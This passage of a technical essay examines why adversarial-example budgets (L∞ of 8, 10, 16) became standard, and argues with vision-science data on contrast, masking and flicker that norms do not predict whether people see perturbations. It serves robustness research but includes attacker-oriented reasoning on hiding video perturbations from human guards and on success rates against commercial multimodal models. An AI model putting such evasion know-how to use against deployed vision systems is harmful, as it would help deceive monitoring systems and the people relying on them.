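| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Still images | Norm far below that of an average image | Perturbed pictures |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Still images | Three earlier papers | An original picture and perturbed versions |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Still images | The 2016 paper, with average image norms measured again | Originals and perturbed pictures |
| Li and colleagues | Video clips | The 2016 paper and Mopuri and colleagues | Original and perturbed frames |

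Mopuri and colleagues write that they chose 10 to add "quasi-imperceptible adversarial noise", and cite the 2016 paper and two earlier papers by Mopuri in support. Li and colleagues give the same purpose, "towards making the perturbation quasi-imperceptible". Neither passage gives a new argument for the number.

Poursaeed and colleagues measured the average L2 and L∞ norms of their test images and found them consistent with the 2016 figures. This agreement was to be expected, because both groups used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The check confirms that the budgets are still about 4% of the image norms, but it doesn't show whether people can see a change of that size.

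The earlier papers perturbed single photographs, which Mopuri and colleagues fed to their classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels. Li and colleagues instead attacked C3D, which takes a clip of 16 frames, each 112 × 112 pixels. They kept the value 10 and did not compare it with the norms of their own frames.

That comparison would probably have changed little for the L∞ budget, because most ordinary daylight frames contain something close to white, so the largest colour value is again near 250. The L2 budget would not have carried over so easily. A frame with the same average brightness as the ImageNet photographs but a quarter of the pixels has half the L2 norm, about 25,000, and 4% of that is 1,000. A whole clip of 16 such frames has an L2 norm of about 100,000, and 4% of that is 4,000. Someone who copied the figure of 2,000 would have allowed 8% on a single frame or 2% on a clip. An author can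 copy an L∞ budget without noticing that the input has changed, which explains why nobody had to reconsider the value.

In an appendix to the 2018 version, Li and colleagues print all 16 frames of a clip from each dataset, before and after perturbation. They say that the UCF-101 frames look very much like the originals, and that on Jester it is "easy to see" that the perturbation is quasi-imperceptible. The appendix shows more frames than the single row in the main text, but the evidence is still the judgment of people who had made the perturbed frames and knew which ones they were.

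### Eight and robust training

A budget has a second use besides limiting attackers. It also tells the designer of a classifier what the classifier has to withstand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the basis of their training method. Their goal is to find the classifier weights θ that solve

minimise, over θ, the average of [ maximum, over δ in S, of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

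Here x is an image, y its correct label, and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner part is a fixed-budget attack on each image. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst perturbation in S does little harm. In practice, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on every batch of training images and trained the classifier on the perturbed images.

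The budget determines which perturbations are in S. If the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation in S can fool the classifier, but one outside S still might. Any claim that a classifier is robust therefore has to state the budget.

Mądry and colleagues say they chose S, the set of allowed perturbations, so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images". They describe the L∞ norm as a natural choice, citing its earlier use by Goodfellow and colleagues, and leave "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" to future research. This is a reason to limit attackers to similar-looking images, but not a reason to choose 8 over 6 or 12.

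*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) states that the robustness claim covers L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs and up to 0.3 on MNIST's handwritten digits. On the 0–255 pixel scale, 0.3 is 76.5, more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget, and a change of that size is obvious on a plain black background. Under both budgets, people can still tell what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues thus used "perceptual similarity" broadly enough to include perturbations that are easy to see, so their choice of 8 is no evidence that a change of 8 is invisible.

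Kurakin and colleagues had already included 8 among their test budgets in 2016, but Mądry and colleagues gave other researchers a strong practical reason to adopt it. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest attack they tried, and they invited the research community to attack it and their MNIST classifier in a public challenge. Anyone who wanted to demonstrate a stronger attack or a more robust CIFAR-10 classifier had to use the same budget, because results at 12 or 4 would not have been comparable with the 46%.

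The same number now appears in work on video. VCR-Bench uses it as a standard value, and *From Pretrain to Pain* justifies it as a way to keep perturbations imperceptible. The number is standard, but its history does not support the claim that viewers won't notice perturbations of that size.

### Sixteen and the 2017 competition

Kurakin and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers at budgets (ε) of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They define an adversarial example as an altered image that is "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original, but they discuss the choice of ε in terms of training and attack success.

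When they added adversarial images to the training data using a single ε throughout, the classifier became robust only to that ε. They therefore drew a new ε for each image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16. Small budgets came up more often than large ones.

A similar range appeared in the competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted programs that attacked image classifiers or defended them, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the evaluation program divided the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Each attack received the budget as an input. The evaluation program then projected every altered image back into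 the budget before passing it to the defences, so exceeding the limit gave an attack no advantage.

*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on attacks for this kind of competition, says the size limit was meant "to ensure the distortions were visually imperceptible". It lists the permitted budgets as whole numbers from 4 to 16, chosen by the organisers at the time of the test, and a time limit of 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. Both rules suit a competition because software can enforce them by measuring running time and changes in colour values. The organisers' program could not measure whether people would notice those changes, so the size limit served as a proxy.

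The stated purpose is also hard to reconcile with the width of the range. A change of 16 is four times a change of 4, and if both are imperceptible, the limit of visibility is above 16. The rules do not cite any measurement of that limit.

In a contest with several budgets, the largest attracts attention because it is the hardest to defend against. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the defence that placed first among 107 teams. It uses a network to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The team trained this network on images from 14 kinds of attack, all with ε = 16, although the competition would also test it at smaller budgets. It still won against 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. Kurakin and colleagues had found that retraining a classifier at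 one budget protects it only at that budget, but a network that removes perturbations may carry over better to smaller ones.

Choices like this help turn a maximum into a default. Once strong defences are trained at 16, a researcher with a new attack has good reason to test it at 16 too. The way these values were described also changed. Akhtar and Mian write that an attack by Kurakin and colleagues seriously harms accuracy even for "very small values" of ε, and give values below 16 as the example. A change of 15 steps out of 255 is about 6% of the full range from black to white.

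### The pressure against smaller budgets

An attacker who knows the classifier's weights and computes a new perturbation for each image can succeed with a small budget. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the attack that takes many small steps cut accuracy to 5.5% at a budget of 4, so a larger budget could have lowered it only slightly further.

Harder tasks need more room. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a generator that produces a perturbation for each image in a single pass, without a separate search. They report its fooling rates at three L∞ budgets:

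| Classifier | Budget 7 | Budget 10 | Budget 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Lowering the budget from 10 to 7 loses 13 to 16 percentage points, while raising it to 13 gains 1 to 8. The same pattern appeared in an attack on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A single fixed perturbation, meant to make the network output a scene of the attacker's choice, got 79.5% of the labels to match at a budget of 5, 92.1% at 10 and 97.2% at 20. For these attacks, 10 happens to be near the point where the gains level off. Authors don't give this as a reason for using 10, but it would have made the value easy to keep.

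The pressure to use a large budget is greatest when the attacker cannot inspect the target model. The attacker then computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four similar classifiers with ε = 16. The fast gradient sign method is a weak attack on the model used to compute the perturbation, but 47% to 59% of its successes transferred. An iterative attack fooled that model more than 99% of the time but transferred in only 9% to 15% of cases, even at this large budget.

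They then varied the budget ε for two copies of the same design that differed in their random starting weights. When they raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the first copy rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second rose by more than 20%. They concluded that an attacker without access to the target has a reason to use a higher ε.

Recent results suggest that the incentive has grown with the difficulty of the targets. FRA-Attack (2026) is aimed at commercial multimodal models, which take in both images and text and whose weights are secret:

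| L∞ budget, pixel scale | Success rate of FRA-Attack |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 16 (default) | 60% |
| 32 | 80% |

Lowering the budget from the default of 16 to 8 would cut the attack's success rate by more than half, to 28%, and at 4 the attack hardly works. If papers on competing attacks report results at 16, a researcher who wanted a less visible perturbation would have to publish that 28% beside much higher figures or rerun all the competing attacks at 8. A budget above 16 would give the new attack an unfair advantage, and reviewers would probably object, so researchers tend to keep 16.

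Authors have a reason to favour budgets at which their attacks succeed, even if viewers notice every perturbation. Because of this incentive, a budget's popularity is weak evidence that its perturbations are invisible. The incentive doesn't show whether a change of 16 is visible.

### What an inherited value can and cannot provide

Copying a budget makes results comparable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the classifier VGG-F on a mixture of normal and perturbed images, then computed a new universal perturbation against it. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Both perturbations had a budget of 10, so the difference reflects the retraining. If the second budget had been 8, no one could have told how much of the drop came from the retraining and how much from the weaker attack.

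The same holds between papers. Mopuri and colleagues compared their generator with the 2016 algorithm on 36 pairings of a classifier used to train the perturbation and a target classifier, which could be the same one. Their perturbations had the higher average fooling rate in all but three pairings, and the mean over all 36 was 66.9%, against 57.7% for the 2016 algorithm. Akhtar, Liu and Mian also needed the 2016 budgets, because a defence against universal perturbations is only convincing if it is tested against perturbations as strong as the published ones.

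The benefit is smaller for video. Even at the same L∞ budget of 10, fooling rates on C3D clips and on photographs are hardly comparable, because the classifiers, datasets and goals all differ. Li and colleagues wanted C3D to miss one action and still recognise the other hundred or so, a goal found in none of the still-image papers in the chain. Keeping the value at 10 mainly helps comparison with later video attacks on the same classifier.

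Four papers describe a budget of 10 as quasi-imperceptible, but a citation adds no evidence about viewers beyond what the cited work had. Two of them take the value from the 2016 paper, a third confirms only the norms of the images, and each then prints its own pictures. Those pictures are some evidence, because readers would have seen at once if a change of 10 had ruined the photographs. But a reader who glances at a small printed picture, often without the original, may miss a faint texture that is obvious on a large screen.

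Even a careful viewing test in 2016 would have covered only particular still perturbations. Its results might not have applied to the moving patterns of Li and colleagues, which the same budget of 10 also allows.

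## What a norm leaves out about human vision

The L∞ and L2 norms measure a perturbation by the numbers in a video file, not by the light a viewer sees from the screen. Whether she notices a change depends on how bright that part of the picture is, how coarse the pattern is, what lies behind it and how it varies over time. The formulas for the norms include none of these factors. As Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) remark in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, neither norm measures perceptual distance, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

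### From stored values to light

Screens do not emit light in proportion to the stored value. On a typical screen, a grey pixel of value v has a luminance (roughly, the brightness of its light as an instrument would measure it) of about

L = L_white × (v / 255)^2.2

The exponent 2.2 is the screen's gamma. Adding 10 to v therefore multiplies the luminance by ((v + 10) / v)^2.2. Here are the results for a screen whose white measures 100 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), in a completely dark room:

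| Grey value | Luminance before and after adding 10 | Increase | Contrast of ±10 stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 and 0.90 cd/m² | 144% | 84% |
| 128 | 22.0 and 25.9 cd/m² | 18% | 17% |
| 230 | 79.7 and 87.5 cd/m² | 10% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the contrast of stripes that alternate between v + 10 and v − 10, using the usual definition for such patterns, (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin).

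The same change of 10 is thus nearly 15 times larger in deep shadow than in a highlight, relative to the light already there. The difference is smaller in an ordinary room, because light reflected off the screen adds to every pixel. If reflections add 1 cd/m², the increase at value 20 falls from 144% to 39%, while the other two barely change.

L∞ and L2 norms also weight the colour channels equally, although the channels contribute differently to luminance. The standard formula for luminance on ordinary screens gives green a weight of 0.72, red 0.21 and blue 0.07. On mid-grey, stripes of ±10 in the green values alone have a luminance contrast of about 12%, and the same stripes in the blue values about 1.2%. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

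### How much contrast people need

The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which a viewer can detect a pattern, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the curve of sensitivity against frequency as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns. Frequency here is the number of pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the visual field, and one degree is about the width of 1 cm seen from 57 cm away.

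In the 1960s, Campbell and Robson measured this curve for stripes of many widths. Sensitivity peaked at 3 cycles per degree, according to *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions*. Sensitivity falls steeply for finer stripes and gradually for coarser ones.

If viewers need roughly 1% contrast to see stripes of the most visible width, ±10 stripes of that width on plain mid-grey have 17 times the contrast needed. Even ±1 stripes, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store, have a contrast of 1.7%, which is above the threshold. This is why a smooth sky can show faint bands. No budget of 8, 10 or 16 can rule out a visible pattern under these conditions, although adversarial perturbations are usually harder to see because they tend to be finer than these stripes and lie on photographs.

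### Fine patterns and enlarged ones

A formula for the curve makes it possible to estimate how much finer patterns gain. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses

H(f) = (0.31 + 0.69f) × e^(−0.29f)

where f is the frequency in cycles per degree and H the relative sensitivity. H peaks at 3 cycles per degree, with a value very close to 1.

The frequency of a pattern depends on how large it appears. Nobody watches video at C3D's 112 × 112 pixels. Take a 24-inch full-HD monitor seen from about 64 cm, which has 40 pixels per degree. The finest possible stripes in a 112-pixel frame alternate from one column to the next. With a peak threshold of 1%, the formula gives these estimates for ±10 stripes on mid-grey:

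| Height of the frame on screen | Cycles per degree | Relative sensitivity | Threshold | Contrast as a multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels (original size) | 20 | 0.04 | 23% | 0.7 |
| 224 pixels | 10 | 0.40 | 2.5% | 7 |
| 448 pixels | 5 | 0.88 | 1.1% | 15 |
| 1,080 pixels (full screen) | 2.1 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 16 |

At its original size, the pattern is just too faint to see, though a viewer with a peak threshold of 0.5% would see it. Enlarged to fill the screen, it has about 16 times the contrast needed to see it. Its L∞ norm is 10 at both sizes, because enlarging the pattern repeats its values without increasing them. Sitting twice as far away would do little to hide the full-screen stripes, because they would have 4.1 cycles per degree, which is still close to the frequency at which contrast sensitivity peaks.

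An attacker who alters a full-size live video stream has to enlarge her 112 × 112 pattern to match, so that it survives when the system shrinks the frames for C3D. A guard watching the stream sees the enlarged pattern, which looks coarser on the screen than in the small frames that Li and colleagues printed side by side in their paper.

Real perturbations mix many spatial frequencies. As a first approximation, a viewer can detect the mixture if any component exceeds the detection threshold for its frequency, so a coarse component can make a mostly fine pattern visible.

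### Masking by texture

These thresholds apply to plain backgrounds. On gravel, foliage or woven cloth, neighbouring pixels already differ by much more than 10, and this contrast makes a small extra change harder to see, an effect vision scientists call masking. According to Choi and Bovik (2018), masking can make a distortion much less visible or hide it completely. A fine ±10 pattern that is clearly visible on a painted wall may therefore go unseen on a gravel path.

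*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that a norm bound is not optimal for human vision, because changes are more visible on flat areas than on textured ones. The watermarking method it describes uses a map of just noticeable differences, which estimates the largest change people would miss at each place in the image. The estimate is higher where the image has strong local gradients. It also accounts for the eye's lower sensitivity on dark backgrounds, which partly offsets the large relative changes in shadows.

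An attacker who computes a perturbation for one known image could use such a map to put the changes where texture hides them, but a universal perturbation cannot adapt to each image. In a care-home corridor, much of the frame is likely to be bare wall and floor, which have little texture to hide changes.

Norms can also be large for changes that people barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a picture by one pixel. Take a 224 × 224 picture that is dark grey (20) on the left and light grey (230) on the right. If the boundary moves one pixel to the left, a single column of 224 pixels changes by 210 in each of the three colour channels. The L∞ norm is 210, or 21 times the usual budget of 10. The L2 norm is 210 × √672, or about 5,440, nearly three times the L2 budget of 2,000. Hardly anyone would notice the shift without flipping between the two versions.

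Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a different ε would not solve the problem. At any given distance from a picture under the norm, some images look obviously different from it and others take a long time to tell apart from it. A smaller budget excludes more visible changes but also more invisible ones.

### Flicker

Video adds the question of how fast the light changes. Kalloniatis and Luu (2005), in *Temporal Resolution*, a chapter of an online textbook on the visual system, give these figures for flickering light:

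| | Bright conditions | Dim conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast needed at the most visible rate | under 1% | about 20% |
| Fastest flicker that people can see | close to 60 cycles per second | about 15 cycles per second |

In bright conditions, flicker is most visible at 15 to 20 cycles per second. A perturbation that switches between +10 and −10 at every frame completes one cycle every two frames, so at 30 frames per second it flickers 15 times a second, which is within that range. At 25 frames per second the rate is 12.5 cycles per second, and at 60 it is 30, both well within the visible range for a bright screen.

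Flicker above the fastest visible rate looks like steady light with the same average luminance. A perturbation that reverses at every frame of a 120-frame-per-second video flickers at 60 cycles per second, close to that limit. On mid-grey, the fused result would be only about 0.8% brighter than the original, because the gamma curve makes the step up in luminance slightly larger than the step down. The frame rate alone can determine whether people see a perturbation, but the norm does not include it.

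The fastest visible flicker rate also depends on brightness and area. It rises with the logarithm of the luminance, so dimming a screen can make a visible flicker invisible. Flicker remains visible at higher rates in large areas than in small ones. Kalloniatis and Luu add that the part of the visual system that responds to short (blue) wavelengths can follow only about 10 to 15 cycles per second.

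Some models combine many of these factors. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), fitted to measurements from 18 studies, predicts contrast sensitivity from a pattern's colour, area, luminance, spatial and temporal frequency, and position in the visual field. *elaTCSF* (2025) is a related model for flicker on displays. An attacker could use models like these to estimate a perturbation's visibility, but would have to supply the screen size, viewing distance, brightness and frame rate, none of which can be derived from ξ.

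### Three perturbations with the same norms

The following perturbations of a 16-frame C3D clip all change every colour value by exactly 10:

- The fixed pattern adds 10 to half of the pixels and subtracts 10 from the other half, in the same places in every frame.
- The reversing pattern starts out the same, but swaps the plus and minus signs at every frame.
- The uniform flicker adds 10 to the whole of one frame and subtracts 10 from the whole of the next.

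The clip has 602,112 colour values, so the L2 norm is 10 × √602,112, or about 7,760, in each case.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | Mean absolute change | Change from frame to frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 10 | 7,760 | 10 | 0 |
| Reversing pattern | 10 | 7,760 | 10 | 20 |
| Uniform flicker | 10 | 7,760 | 10 | 20 |

The uniform flicker should be the easiest to see. It changes the whole picture at once, and on mid-grey at 30 frames per second it has a contrast of 17%, when people can detect flicker this fast at less than 1%. The fixed pattern does not flicker, so its visibility depends on its coarseness and the texture behind it. If the camera pans, it may also stand out like dirt on a window, because it stays put while the scene moves.

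The visibility of the reversing pattern depends on the size of its patches. If they are large, each one flickers much like the uniform version. If they are single pixels shown at their original size, the eye blurs neighbouring plus and minus pixels together, and most of the flicker cancels out. The reversing pattern and the uniform flicker both have a value of 20 in the last column of the table, so even a limit on frame-to-frame change would not distinguish them. Average brightness would, because it jumps at every frame of the uniform flicker but stays practically constant under the reversing pattern.

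It is easy to prove that a norm cannot register such differences. Write the perturbation as frames r₁, r₂, …, r_T. Then

‖r‖₂² = ‖r₁‖₂² + ‖r₂‖₂² + … + ‖r_T‖₂²

‖r‖∞ = max(‖r₁‖∞, ‖r₂‖∞, …, ‖r_T‖∞)

An attacker can reorder the frames of a perturbation without changing either norm, because a sum and a maximum do not depend on the order of their terms. For example, rearranging the uniform flicker into eight bright frames followed by eight dark ones leaves the clip with one jump of 20 instead of 15 such jumps. If the pattern repeats, it flickers about 1.9 times a second instead of 15, and looks like a slow pulse rather than a rapid flutter.

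The L2,1 norm that Wei and colleagues used for video does not help here, because it is also a sum over the frames. The same problem arises within a frame, where shuffling a perturbation's pixels can turn broad blotches into fine grain without changing the norm.

### What video engineers found about temporal noise

People who work on video compression met this problem before adversarial attacks on video existed. Their traditional measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is calculated from the average squared error:

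PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared error)

PSNR is computed from the average squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so it is the L2 norm in another form. All three perturbations above have a PSNR of 28.1 decibels. Yang and Wu (2010), in *Video quality metric for temporal fluctuation measurement*, point out that PSNR assesses single images and so cannot correctly measure fluctuation over time. A 1996 American standard had already included a measure based on subtracting consecutive frames, as the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences explains in a tutorial on video quality.

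In *Considering temporal variations of spatial visual distortions in video quality assessment*, Ninassi, Le Meur and colleagues (2009) designed a video quality score around the observation that changes in a distortion over time, including periodic ones, can greatly alter how people perceive it. Their program divides a video into short segments of space and time, roughly matched to what the eye takes in during one fixation, and evaluates how the distortion varies within each. It then combines the results over the whole picture and the whole video. In tests on videos with varied content, the score consistently outperformed existing ones.

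*Measurement of compression-induced temporal artifacts in subjective and objective video quality assessment* isolated the effect of time more directly by studying mosquito noise, the shimmering specks around edges in compressed video. It compared two versions of a filter that removes the specks. One worked on each frame separately, and the other also used neighbouring frames. Viewers' choices between pairs of videos showed that perceived quality has a purely temporal component.

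*Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) draws on this research to criticise an adversarial attack on video that works by flickering. It states that people detect artefacts that change over time more easily than spatial ones, citing Ninassi and colleagues and *Evaluating video quality with temporal noise* (Zhao and Yu, 2010). As a general rule, this goes further than the observation by Ninassi and colleagues. They say that temporal change can greatly modify perception, which could include making a distortion harder to see.

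*Flicker Sensitive Motion Tuned Video Quality Assessment* (2016) describes an illusion, found by Suchow and Alvarez, in which objects seem to stop changing colour, brightness or shape once they move fast enough as a group. Motion in a video may therefore hide much of a flicker that would be annoying in a still scene. Choi and Bovik say this kind of masking is poorly understood. So the vision figures above are more reliable for a fixed camera and a quiet scene than for a crowd or a football match.

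### The case for norm budgets

Most researchers who use norm budgets know that these budgets are a crude model of human vision, but they have good reasons to use them. A norm is quick to compute, works for any image or task, and makes projection easy. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) lists these properties and calls norm limits a natural starting point for studying robustness.

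A norm budget can also make it possible to prove that no allowed perturbation will change a classifier's answer. For example, a classifier might compute 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ from three pixels and answer "yes" if the result is positive. Under an L∞ budget of 8, an attacker can reduce the result by at most 8 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 28, by lowering x₁ and x₃ by 8 and raising x₂ by 8. If the original result was 30, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. Proving the same for every change that viewers would miss would first require a formula for what viewers miss.

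The proofs are much harder for deep networks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or need a lot of extra computation. They also report a wide gap between the damage attacks achieve and the damage certificates can rule out. They call norm limits "tractable but incomplete".

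In their 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded attacker is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. They defend it because a precise rule makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. They also argue that a classifier that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although passing the norm-bounded test does not rule out such failures.

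They give three reasons to study defences, and invisibility matters little to two of them. An engineer who wants to know the worst that random disturbances could do to a system has no human observer to deceive. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, but a deliberate search within a budget can find it. A researcher who wants to compare machines with people needs pictures that people still recognise, whether or not they can see the noise. Only someone defending against a real attacker may need to know what a human observer would notice.

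Gilmer and colleagues had criticised that last group a year earlier. They report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. In Gilmer and colleagues' view, it has not. The best defences simply train against the norm. To illustrate this, they attacked the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, and the classifier failed every time, though the digits remained easy to read. Drawing a single random line across the picture also worked, after a median of six tries.

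They add that many defences cause classifiers to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so an attacker who just submits ordinary pictures until one fails would find a defended classifier easier to beat than an undefended one. Goodfellow, an author of both the critique and the 2019 guide, partly disagreed in notes to the critique. He argued that work on small-norm perturbations can be useful basic research, with possible consequences for security later.

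The two papers agree that passing a norm test does not make a system secure. They differ over how useful the test is, which depends partly on the size of the budget. The claim that failure carries over to realistic settings assumes that a realistic attacker could use the perturbation that caused the failure. That assumption may be false if the perturbation must be invisible and the budget is large enough to allow visible patterns. For example, a classifier could fail at ε = 16 only on perturbations that any guard would notice. A correctly run norm test would then provide little evidence about invisible attacks.

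More recent work still defends norm budgets but states their limits more plainly. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks against language models has become harder to evaluate. It describes norm budgets in earlier work as a "proxy for preserving visual similarity", and robustness within the budget as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. It recommends equally well-defined problems for language models so that researchers can measure progress, and notes that even the norm-bounded problem remains unsolved after a decade. It also asks researchers to state whether a paper studies a real security risk or aims at scientific understanding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the set of perturbations within a budget "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

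Some authors now apply the same caution to their own attacks. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses the standard 8/255 budget on still images and reports that a minority of the altered images show visible changes on close inspection. It calls the perturbation small and bounded, and makes "no claim of invisibility".

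## Whether norms and similarity scores agree with human judgement

Norms leave out much of what determines whether people see a change. They could still work well enough in practice if perturbations of equal norm tended to be about equally visible. Several groups have tested this with human participants, and some also tested similarity scores, which engineers designed to match human judgement better than norms do.

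### Pictures that are close in norm but look different

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether closeness in norm is necessary for two pictures to look alike (pictures that look alike are always close in norm) and whether it is sufficient (pictures that are close in norm always look alike).

Two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large, as can happen when one is a slightly moved copy of the other. Sharif and colleagues point to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse that earlier researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. It still looks like the same horse, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values differ from the original, and the largest change is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

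To test sufficiency, they recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten options. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw versions that fooled a classifier but were meant to look the same to people. The remaining participants saw versions with a similar norm that were meant to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels:

| Norm and pictures | Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to look the same | Meant to mislead people |
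|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST digits | Under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 (0–1 scale) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 (0–1 scale) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. A program made both sets of altered photographs, using changes of the same norm but aiming for a high SSIM in one set and a low SSIM in the other. SSIM measures how similar two pictures are in their local structure.

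The changes Sharif and colleagues tested are larger than the usual budgets. An L∞ norm of 0.1 is 25.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and an L2 norm of 6 is a root mean square change of about 28 in each colour value. They accept that lower limits might be sufficient, although attacks might then fail. They also measured whether people recognised the content, which is a more lenient test than whether people could detect the change. Even so, the L∞ perturbations meant to look the same cut people's accuracy from 91% to 79%, and a change that makes a picture harder to recognise must be perceptible.

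### How SSIM and LPIPS work

In the tests on photographs, SSIM separated the pictures people could recognise from the ones that misled them, when the norm could not. To compute it, a program slides a small window, say 7 × 7 pixels, over both pictures and compares them at each position:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] × [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two pictures, which is high when they get lighter and darker in the same places. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

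With the usual constants, changes of 10 on the pixel scale give these scores within a window:

| Original | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey wall, value 128 | All pixels +10 | 0.997 |
| Plain grey wall, value 128 | Half the pixels +10, half −10 | 0.37 |
| Gravel, standard deviation 40 | Half the pixels +10, half −10, unrelated to the gravel | 0.97 |

All three changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms. SSIM is much lower for the pattern on the wall than for the same pattern on gravel, so it partly accounts for masking. But it does not depend on how large the picture appears, so a pattern too fine to see from the sofa still scores 0.37. A uniform change in brightness also barely lowers it. If a video of the wall flickers between +10 and −10, each frame on its own scores about 0.997, although people would easily see the flicker.

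Sharif and colleagues found other failures. The shifted horse scored only 0.36. A portrait in which they replaced one actor's face with another's scored 0.95 against the original, higher than the 0.87 for the original face with random noise added.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. Despite its name it is a distance, so 0 means identical and higher values mean less alike. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

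1. Run each picture through the network and record the outputs of its layers. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers at every position.
2. Scale each list so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by √(w × h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the lists for the two pictures: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

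The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the numbers by weights learned from people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS values therefore depend on the version and the network, so small differences in the values between papers mean little.

### The point at which people notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested distance measures without picking a budget. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until it became just noticeable. If a measure matches human vision, all just-noticeable versions of a picture should be the same distance from the original, whatever kind of change produced them.

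The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and changed each in ten ways. Two were attacks on the classifier Inception v3, using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The other eight moved chosen colour values towards mid-grey, such as a single red value, 288 scattered values, those in a small rectangle or those in the whole picture. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change and could return to the original at any time. Of the 68 people who took part, 42 passed all four attention checks.

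One comparison rules out every p-norm at once. A p-norm is the general form of L2, with the power p in place of 2:

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Two perturbations that each change 288 values by the same amount have the same p-norm for every p, so no choice of p can explain why one is easier to see than the other. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a strength of 37, but needed a strength of 62 when the 288 values were scattered at random.

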